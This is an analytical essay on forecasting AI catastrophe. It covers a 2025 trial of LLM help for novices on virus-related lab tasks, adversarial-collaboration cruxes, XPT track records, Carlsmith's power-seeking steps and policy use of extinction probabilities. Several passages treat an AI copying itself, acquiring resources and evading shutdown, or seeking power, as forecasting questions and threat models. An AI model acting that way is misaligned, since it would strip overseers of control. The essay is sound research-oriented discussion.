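The later survey was mainly about a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. About half could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The rest had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

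The participants worked alone for eight weeks, with minimal guidance, on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare this result with the forecasts that the institute had collected before anyone knew it:

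| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the superforecasters and the virologists. Of the 15 most accurate people across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

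This is the reverse of the XPT's benchmark results, where the domain experts did better. The evidence is thin, though, because none of the differences between groups was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.065). Parry and colleagues consider the ranking robust because the medians kept the same order in more than 75% of random resamples of the data, but the ranking could well be due to chance.

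The virologists' largest error was overestimating how often novices would succeed without AI. They expected a success rate more than four times the actual one, perhaps because experienced scientists forget how hard the work is for a beginner. They also seem to have expected a smaller proportional effect from AI than the superforecasters did. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling, although comparing medians gives only a rough idea of what individuals believed.

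A base rate could also have helped. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social-science studies. Hong's team made the same error when planning the trial, assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it.

### Why a high test score brought so little help

The models in the trial included o3, which had matched top virologists a few months earlier. Part of the explanation is that experts write the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, using technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and people with AI requested the right materials about as often as people without it.

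Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the group with AI came to see AI as less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced it would have helped.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, but 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the models, such as a photograph of their cells. However, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this comparison.

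The trial was also too small to show that AI doesn't help. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate, so the result is compatible with either harm or a large benefit.

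The AI group did better on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range includes no effect. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

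The safest reading is that AI gave modest help with individual steps in mid-2025, but its help with the whole sequence remains unproven. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and tools may give novices more help. The trial could also overstate the risk, because it supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

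The trial only slightly lowered forecasts of catastrophe. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The outbreak question covers accidental releases as well as deliberate attacks, so part of the risk doesn't depend on whether AI can teach novices. The respondents also predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. A repeat would test whether they are now underestimating AI, as the virology forecasters did.

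### Two camps on AI catastrophe

The biological studies deal with one route to disaster, but in April and May 2023 the institute brought together people who disagreed about AI catastrophe as a whole, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. Karger was referring to this project when he said that people had come to understand one another's arguments but had hardly changed their views. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 11 of the 22 participants were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The other 11 were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

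The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI.

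The two sides mostly agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, whether it would develop goals that endanger people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

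These groups represent the two forecasting styles better than the XPT's superforecasters and experts do. The sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants gave such reasoning more weight and thought base rates were a poor guide to something so new.

The concerned group also used a reference class, since the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. One member lowered their estimate after learning more about how often that had happened. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the difference in style could come from the positions themselves, because people who expect nothing unprecedented can point to history, while people who expect a break with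 history have to supply a theory. If the reader is right, some of the concerned participants may rely on base rates when they forecast other subjects.

### Questions that would change their minds

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Staff turned 33 of these into forecasting questions that took up to ten minutes each to answer, and wrote four more detailed versions that took about an hour each. Participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The institute then calculated the risk implied by a "no".

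A good crux is a question that could realistically go either way and whose answer would change a forecaster's estimate a lot. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If AI does this, her estimate of the risk rises to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%. A sceptic at 0.1% can't expect to move nearly as far, since he can give at most a 10% chance to his estimate ever reaching 1%.

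The table shows the median answers to six of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
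| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI kills large numbers of people in two separate events, more in the second | 5% | 0.25% | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

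Each side would pay most attention to changes of mind among people it already trusts. The safety researchers' views would have a large effect on the concerned group and none on the sceptics.

The question about METR would do the most to bring the sides together, and it was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In a typical pair, the sceptic's forecast was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%. A "yes" would widen that gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would move further than the sceptic, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Given how likely the pair think each answer is, the gap is expected to shrink by only about one point.

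People may not revise their estimates as they predicted. In a ten-minute version of the question about deadly AI events, the concerned group's median forecast was that a "yes" would raise the risk to 37%. In an hour-long version, it was that a "yes" would lower the risk to 17%, although individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some had lowered them during the project because policymakers were paying more attention to AI. The virology experts' predicted fivefold rise in risk looks like another example.

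### What can be scored by late 2026

The institute expected most of the collaboration's questions to resolve in 2030, so the forecasts can't be scored fairly in 2026. As with the Metaculus questions about when something would happen, scoring them now would count only the events that had already occurred. That would favor the concerned group, whose median probability was higher in 30 of the 37 questions and versions.

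Other questions can't resolve early. One concerns average US economic growth from 2023 to 2030, and another, on whether the superforecasters change their minds, depends on what they say in 2030. An alarming incident wouldn't settle the METR question, because an evaluator must conclude that AI has all three abilities. Wording may also cause problems. One concerned participant complained that a forecast about AI systems seeking power and resources was nearly meaningless because its resolution depended entirely on who judged it.

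The questions that best show which group forecasts better may have little to do with catastrophe. The concerned group gave an 80% chance of a requirement to test AI systems, and the sceptics gave 10%. A "yes" would therefore give a Bayes factor of 8 in favour of the concerned group, and a "no" would give 4.5 in favour of the sceptics. But the median participant in each group would not change their estimate of the risk on learning the answer. On the METR question, a "yes" would give a factor of 25 in favour of the concerned group, but a "no" would give only 1.3 in favour of the sceptics.

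The sceptics' forecasts on capabilities were sometimes higher than the concerned group's. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems, against the concerned group's 10%, and 70% on AI coding, against 65%. If AI succeeds at both, the sceptics will have forecast more accurately on these questions, even though they were the less worried group.

Forecasts of actual harm have the fewest known outcomes of all. One of the few is Kokotajlo's expectation that AI-written propaganda would increase, which didn't happen, and he gave no probability. The collaboration also asked participants whether a cyberattack breach would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance and the sceptics 10%, but the answer would barely affect either side's estimate of existential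 risk.

As with the rare events in the XPT, low forecasts will probably score well on the deadliest of these questions, but this will be only weak evidence in their favour. If AI doesn't kill large numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the Bayes factor favouring the sceptics' 0.25% forecast over the concerned group's 5% will be only 1.05.

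## Whether accuracy on AI progress justifies trust on catastrophe

Few outcomes are available for scoring forecasts of catastrophe, and a forecaster's record on AI progress is a useful substitute only if skill at one carries over to the other. The XPT offers the most direct evidence on this, because the same people answered short-run questions and estimated the risks by 2100.

### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

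After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy in forecasting 2024 and the various estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

For AI, the long-run question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the spread of answers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*:

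| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts' 75th percentile is 48 times their 25th. Trusting the experts therefore still leaves a wide range of estimates, and the accuracy scores can't narrow it because accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar estimates. For extinction from any cause, the median estimates were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

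The near-zero correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates does not rule out a modest link. With 169 participants, the margin of error is roughly 0.15 either way. Luck in the short-run scores also pulls the correlation towards zero. If half of the variation in the scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14. The scores included questions on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and a score based only on AI questions might correlate differently with estimates of AI risk. The result does rule out a strong link between general short-run accuracy and either high or low estimates of risk.

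The scores don't separate forecasters who are worried about AI risk from those who aren't because the two groups made similar short-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but ordinary ones about the next few years. According to the tournament's report, the most and least concerned participants also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people give nearly the same forecasts for 2024, the results for 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100.

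Karger and colleagues attribute the pattern to a search for confirming evidence, but it also fits a consistent view. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people at most things, and that this is decades away, should also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The same article also reports that the strong believers overestimated the long-range AI-risk forecasts of people they had been debating for months, which is harder to explain this way.

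According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk from every source. This may be only weak evidence for the low estimates, even though the skill was correlated with forecasting accuracy in earlier experiments. Superforecasters did better than experts at it only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may come from familiarity.

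Some good forecasters also have high estimates of AI risk. A commenter on the institute's announcement listed Samotsvety, the Metaculus crowd and Peter Wildeford as unusually strong performers in a general forecasting contest, and noted that all three put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster did. He admitted that the list was tiny and that he might have noticed it because he shared their view. Samotsvety's forecasters had also badly underestimated progress on MATH, so their good general record and fairly high estimate of risk came with a poor forecast on a major AI question.

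### Whether forecasting skill lasts over decades

Few studies have compared short-run and long-run forecasts by the same people. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to mark right or wrong. Others are precise but can't be checked, because the information was never public or the agency that measured the quantity stopped doing so. The review does include some checkable forecasts. In 1980, forecasters expected the world's population to rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so they were only a few per cent too high. Population is nearly ideal for extrapolation, though, because most people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born.

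The best test of skill comes from forecasts that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later led the Good Judgment Project, collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, once the 25-year outcomes were known. Specialists and generalists had estimated which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. Specialists had postgraduate training in a relevant field and saw the topic as central to their professional identity.

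Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on topics where specialists had shown no advantage at short range. So within a topic, a group's short-run record gave some indication of its long-run record. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock's team argued that these results undercut two common generalisations, that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls the further ahead either group forecasts.

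For AI, this is mildly encouraging about the XPT experts' long-run capability forecasts, because they had a short-run advantage on that topic. It is much less helpful on extinction. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well. They kept only variables that changed between 5% and 25% of the time over 25 years, and a specialist could score well by seeing that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to become a nuclear power. Humans have never gone extinct, and there is no list of countries to rank. Their longest scored forecasts also covered 25 years, whereas the XPT's ran for 78. They did ask about nuclear war over 50 and 100 years, but the last of those forecasts can't be scored until 2097.

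The team acknowledged the study's faults, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and too little time for participants to think. They also tested how far the results depended on events that could easily have gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. A single event that nobody could have predicted in detail would therefore have changed the conclusion about who forecast better.

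Long-run forecasts can also go wrong when people fail to compound yearly risks. Tetlock's team gives the example of someone who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Many people give almost the same answer for 5 years as for 25, because they judge how dangerous the situation feels and then attach a number to it. Someone can therefore be well calibrated on one-year questions and still misstate the risk over a century. Someone who overestimates the yearly risk and fails to compound it may also end up roughly right by accident.

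*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it an open problem whether track records extend to long-range questions, and recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. It also treats knowing which forecasters best predict AI progress as a key input for weighting their longer-range forecasts. That seems sensible for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but for forecasts of harm it assumes that track records carry over, which is the open problem.

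The XPT's organisers set questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050 so that they could compare the same people's accuracy over different time spans, which would supply some of the missing evidence. The 2030 results will show whether forecasters who did well over two years also did well over eight, and whether those who did well over eight years hold different views about extinction from the rest.

### How much the benchmark results move the estimate

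Someone who still wants to give the experts full credit for doing better on AI could start by trusting each group equally and treating the two medians, 3% and 0.38%, as the only candidate estimates. This person would then shift trust according to the Bayes factors from the XPT's four AI results, assuming that skill on those questions transfers fully to extinction. The final estimate would be the average of the two medians, weighted by trust.

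The starting estimate is 1.7%, halfway between the medians. The combined factor in the experts' favour is about 65 if the four results were independent, and about 2.8 if a single surprise about language models accounted for all four.

| How the four results count | Bayes factor | Trust in the experts | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 50% | 1.7% |
| As one result, with partial transfer | 1.7 | 63% | 2.0% |
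| As one result, with full transfer | 2.8 | 74% | 2.3% |
| As four independent results, with full transfer | 65 | Over 98% | 3.0% |

The second row, for partial transfer, uses the square root of 2.8, one simple way to halve the weight of the evidence. Nobody has measured how much of the skill transfers, so any of the rows could be right.

Even on the most generous assumptions, the estimate doesn't quite double. It is an average of two numbers, the larger of which is 3%, so success in forecasting benchmarks can't raise it above that. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% or one in a million needs other reasons.

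The choice of average matters about as much as the evidence. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean for small probabilities because it treats a step from 0.1% to 1% like a step from 1% to 10%. The geometric mean of the medians is 1.1%. Counting the benchmarks as one result raises it to 1.8%, about the same as the ordinary average before any evidence.

The calculation also depends on which forecasting record is used. The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, so someone who thinks forecasting extinction is more like forecasting world events in general than forecasting MATH scores should stay at 1.7%. The laboratory trial might even push the estimate the other way, because superforecasters came closer than virologists did, although that difference could easily have been due to chance.

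The absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about which group to trust. If the experts' 3% were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, it would come to about 0.039% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.005% a year. At those rates, the chance of no catastrophe in the four years since the tournament closed was 99.84% by the experts' estimate and 99.98% by the superforecasters'. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would now put 49.97% on the experts and 50.03% on the superforecasters.

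Assuming a constant yearly risk also makes quiet early years look like stronger evidence than they are. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, hundreds of times lower than an even spread would imply, so they placed nearly all the risk after 2030. If both groups see little risk in the early years, quiet early years are little evidence against either.

Even if humanity reaches 2100 intact, the likelihood ratio will be 0.97 divided by 0.9962, or 0.974, which will lower trust in the experts only from 50% to 49.3%. Other evidence would have to come from events short of extinction and from the reasons behind the forecasts.

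### Faster progress and low estimates of risk

The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result it achieved in 2025. People who worry about AI can reasonably ask why anyone should believe the same group's low estimates of extinction risk. If those estimates were low because the forecasters expected AI to stay weak for a long time, they should rise now that the expectation looks wrong.

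A survey the organisers ran after the tournament lets us check how much of the estimate depended on that. They asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or that had transformed the world about as much.

| | Risk by 2100 | Risk by 2100 if general AI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
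| Superforecasters (78) | 0.225% | 1% |
| Domain experts (21 and 23) | 2% | 6% |

These figures differ from the tournament's medians because only some participants answered and the wording was different. If superforecasters had become certain that general AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would have more than quadrupled but remained below the experts' original estimate. The experts' estimate would have tripled under the same condition. The ratio between the groups' estimates would have shrunk from about nine to six, so the expected speed of AI explains only a modest part of the disagreement.

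The two answers also limit the probability that superforecasters can have given to general AI arriving by 2070. If extinction is 1% likely in a world where it arrives by then, and 0.225% likely overall, the chance of its arrival by then can be at most 22.5%. (Medians need not obey this rule exactly, but individuals should.) A superforecaster who has since raised that chance to 80% should put extinction at 0.8% or more. That is a large change, and a superforecaster who was surprised by recent progress should make it, but the estimate would still be well short of the 20% that worried researchers give.

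Similarly, in the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, the sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned participants that AI would surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100. Their low estimates of catastrophic risk did not come from doubts about what AI could eventually do.

The sceptics doubted that disaster would come soon. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the project also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction caused by AI and cases in which AI caused the population to fall by half or more along with a large drop in well-being. The concerned group gave these outcomes a 40% chance and the sceptics gave them 30%, although the two groups' estimates of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

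If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over 1,000 years, the risk by 2100 would be about 2.7%, over twenty times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. Part of the difference comes from the wider definition used for the 30%, but they evidently placed most of the danger after 2100. Their forecast for this century therefore depends heavily on how fast AI advances. If AI reaches each stage decades before they expected, some of the risk they put in the decades just after 2100 belongs in this century.

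How much the sceptics' benchmark errors should count against their estimates of catastrophe depends on what they thought would delay the danger. If they were waiting for AI to become capable, the errors count heavily. If they thought that institutions would take a century or two to hand over control, or that AI would need that long to build its own factories, a perfect score on a mathematics exam changes little. People who underestimated capabilities should therefore raise their estimates of risk, but their benchmark errors don't show by how much. It is no safer to infer that people who expected rapid progress deserve more trust. In the AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate on benchmarks than the rest.

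### The steps between capability and catastrophe

Defenders of the low estimates often point out that a catastrophe would require several things besides powerful AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070, which the XPT's organisers cited in their background material, sets out these conditions. He gave a 65% chance that advanced, goal-pursuing AI systems would be possible and affordable to build, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. He then gave a 40% chance that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than ones that do, and a 65% chance that some power-seeking systems would then do serious damage, perhaps over a trillion dollars' worth.

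Those four probabilities multiply to about 14%. Two more steps, from serious damage to a permanent catastrophe, brought his total to about 5%. Benchmark scores bear mostly on the first step. If recent progress made someone certain of that step, its probability would rise from 65% to 100%, and the total would rise from about 5% to about 8%. Even a perfect forecast of capabilities would raise the total no further, because nearly all the uncertainty lies in the remaining steps.

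Nobody has a forecasting record on most of these steps. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that long-range forecasts depend on so many conditional outcomes that the XPT's answers for 2100 are more like opinion polls than forecasts. In the laboratory trial, AI models that matched expert virologists on a written test gave novices little measurable help in finishing the work, which shows how much can go wrong at a single step.

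Expertise in AI may matter less for the later steps, some of which look more like politics than computer science. One XPT reader argued that extinction caused by AI would probably involve a struggle between AI systems and armed states, and that people who have built a good AI model know no more about such struggles than anyone else. On this view, experts are the better guides to the early steps, and superforecasters, with their record on geopolitics, to the later ones. But that record is on whether governments will fall or missiles will be launched within a few months, in a world where people run all the governments, so it may not carry over to conflicts with AI systems.

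The XPT teams that doubted extinction talked about logistics more than base rates. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. Another argued that an AI system would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate all raccoons, since neither would threaten it. These arguments concern a particular case and are as speculative as the ones on the other side. They should be judged on their merits, and a forecaster's good Brier score on elections doesn't make them stronger.

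The best reply from the worried side is that the lack of a track record weakens the case for low estimates too. A person who says 0.38% has also forecast every step, and has concluded that the steps will almost certainly not all happen. If there are six steps, the experts' estimate of 3% corresponds to an average chance of about 56% at each, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 40%. Neither figure is extreme, and most people would have trouble saying whether a step about human institutions deserved 40% or 56%. Over six steps, that small difference is enough to produce the gap between the two groups.

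Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps are also easy to bias. One participant suspected that people who can't picture a step clearly tend to give it a probability near 50%, which produces about 6% after four steps and 3% after five, whatever the true probability. The method can leave out other routes to the same disaster, which would make the total too low.

The further steps therefore weaken the case for trusting the experts' 3% estimate because of their success on benchmarks, but they don't support the 0.38% estimate either. To test the forecasters further, researchers could write questions about the later steps that resolve within a few years, such as whether companies give AI systems control of important infrastructure or whether governments act on warnings. If the two groups' forecasts really are 56% and 40% at each step, around sixty independent questions would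 usually be enough to show which group is more accurate. It would be hard to find sixty that are independent and resemble the steps that matter.

### When both groups err in the same direction

AI progress surprised both experts and superforecasters, a fact that comparing the two groups can obscure. If both underestimated progress, a reader might conclude that the true risk is above 3% and that neither group's median is right.

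Both groups erred in the same direction on AI, as happens when people share information and assumptions. Averaging their forecasts removes the errors that differ between people but leaves the shared ones, so the median of all participants, though it did very well over the 38 questions, does not protect against them on AI.

Underestimating how fast AI would improve at tests doesn't show that forecasters also underestimate its consequences. The participants who made that error overestimated progress in green technology. Metaculus users who underestimated benchmark scores overestimated chip performance per dollar and the number of research papers. Every group that forecast the laboratory trial expected AI to help novices more than it did. Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI systems can do on tests and, in the few cases with known answers, to overestimate the consequences, of which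 extinction would be the most extreme.

Shared error is a reason for wider uncertainty, which affects the average because a probability as low as 0.38% can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that both groups are badly wrong. If the risk in that case is really 20%, as the concerned researchers in the adversarial collaboration thought, the 2.3% calculated above rises to 4.1%. If the risk in that case is practically zero, the estimate falls to 2.1%.

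The same arithmetic can be abused, because anyone can raise an estimate by imagining a worse possibility and giving it a small weight. The forecasting record gives no basis for choosing between a weight of one in ten and one in a thousand, so people must again judge arguments to choose it. The shared error on benchmarks shows only that the weight should not be zero and that a range as narrow as 0.38% to 3% is too confident.

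The numbers may also be off for a reason unrelated to AI. When the institute surveyed the public, the median risk of extinction was about 5% if people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events, a difference of more than five orders of magnitude from wording alone. A member of the institute's staff thought superforecasters and experts would be much less affected, because they are used to probabilities or had already settled their views, but nobody had tested this. In his 2024 interview, Karger said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. If a change of format moved the superforecasters' answer even tenfold, it would matter more than any evidence from the benchmark scores.

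### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think trying to choose between these estimates is misguided. They argue that governments should not base policy on any probability of extinction from AI, because officials owe people a justification for restricting them, and no forecaster can supply one.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to count past cases, as insurers do for car accidents. For extinction caused by AI, they think the proposed reference classes, such as extinct animals or the industrial revolution, give no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another is to derive the probability from a trusted model. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the size that would cause a global disaster. No such model exists for AI.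 That leaves a person's judgement, and they point out that such estimates vary by orders of magnitude.

A good track record might justify trusting a forecaster's judgement about catastrophe, but the essay argues against this. It imagines a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections has nothing to do with aliens. The essay adds that track records can't show who exaggerates tiny risks. Its example compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The essay calculates that, on ordinary questions, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to have the better log score. With the Brier score, each would need about a trillion.

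The figures assume that the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and the same reasoning gives roughly 100,000 questions for the log score. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance. A tournament could conceivably ask that many, but the XPT had only 38 resolved questions, and overestimating the risk of a nuclear accident doesn't prove that a forecaster also overestimates the risk from AI. Their conclusion holds in practice, but they go too far in calling the error undetectable.

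Some of their other arguments are weaker. They say the log score gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate, because it infinitely penalizes a forecast of zero if the event happens, so someone with a wide range of estimates will report the higher end. But they note in a footnote that such a person does best by reporting the average of the range. For someone who finds 0.01% and 10% equally plausible, the average is about 5%, which looks high but is the correct figure for weighing expected losses. They also say that anyone who insists on using these numbers should prefer the forecasting experts, since domain experts have done worse in past research. But domain experts did better on the XPT's AI questions, and specialists did better on nuclear weapons in the study of 25-year forecasts.

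Their argument about selection bias is stronger. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A few election results would expose such a bias in election forecasts, but nothing comparable will expose it in forecasts of extinction. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. High estimates are being used to argue for restricting AI, so they think the burden of proof lies with the people who offer those estimates.

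For forecasts of AI milestones, however, they accept a good track record as evidence that a forecaster will keep predicting well. Their warning is about what the milestones mean. They agreed with Metaculus users' 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate-level exams, a measure they think is of little use to policymakers.

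Karger answered arguments like theirs by saying that officials rely on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. A hearing on AI risk already assumes that the risk is large enough to discuss. Publishing the numbers lets people see where they disagree, much as economists have published surveys of expected inflation since the 1960s. He also conceded that policymakers find it harder to act on a "black box number" from strangers than on an explanation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the XPT's estimates and calls it the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe, but adds that its forecasts are not necessarily correct.

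Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the essay made a simpler objection, asking why, when the risk is uncertain, the policies shouldn't also have to help if it turns out to be high. The essay also states confidently that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it isn't obvious how anyone could know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

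The disagreement about numbers may matter less for decisions than it seems. With about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means 30 million. Either is enough to justify a great deal of spending on prevention. The XPT's participants apparently agreed, since superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the threats.

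The choice of estimate matters for expensive policies. Suppose a restriction would cut the risk by a tenth and is worth adopting only if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points of risk. It passes on the experts' estimate, which gives 0.3 points, and fails on the superforecasters', which gives 0.04. The benchmark results can't settle whether to adopt it, because they raise the averaged estimate from 1.7% to somewhere between 2% and 3%, and the policy already passes at 1.7%. The decision would depend on whether someone averages the two groups' estimates or chooses one, and on the claim that the restriction would cut the risk by a tenth, which is at least as speculative as the risk itself.

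Another reader of the essay raised a problem with that last number. People can estimate the danger asteroids would pose if nobody acted, then estimate how much a space mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because the companies that build AI systems also work to make them controllable so they can sell them. A forecaster who says 3% is already including a guess about how hard people will try to prevent disaster. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the technology but give different numbers because one is more confident that governments and companies will respond.

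In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed a more modest use for good forecasters that avoids much of this. Forecasters would track several early signs of a long-run danger, each closely related to the danger but only loosely related to the others. Their skill at those questions could be scored, and officials would rely on them only over the time horizons on which they had been tested. Karger and colleagues expected the most useful forecasters to be those who quickly revise their short-range forecasts as events unfold. They thought that foresight of one to five years could save a great many lives if it prompted small, timely policy changes.
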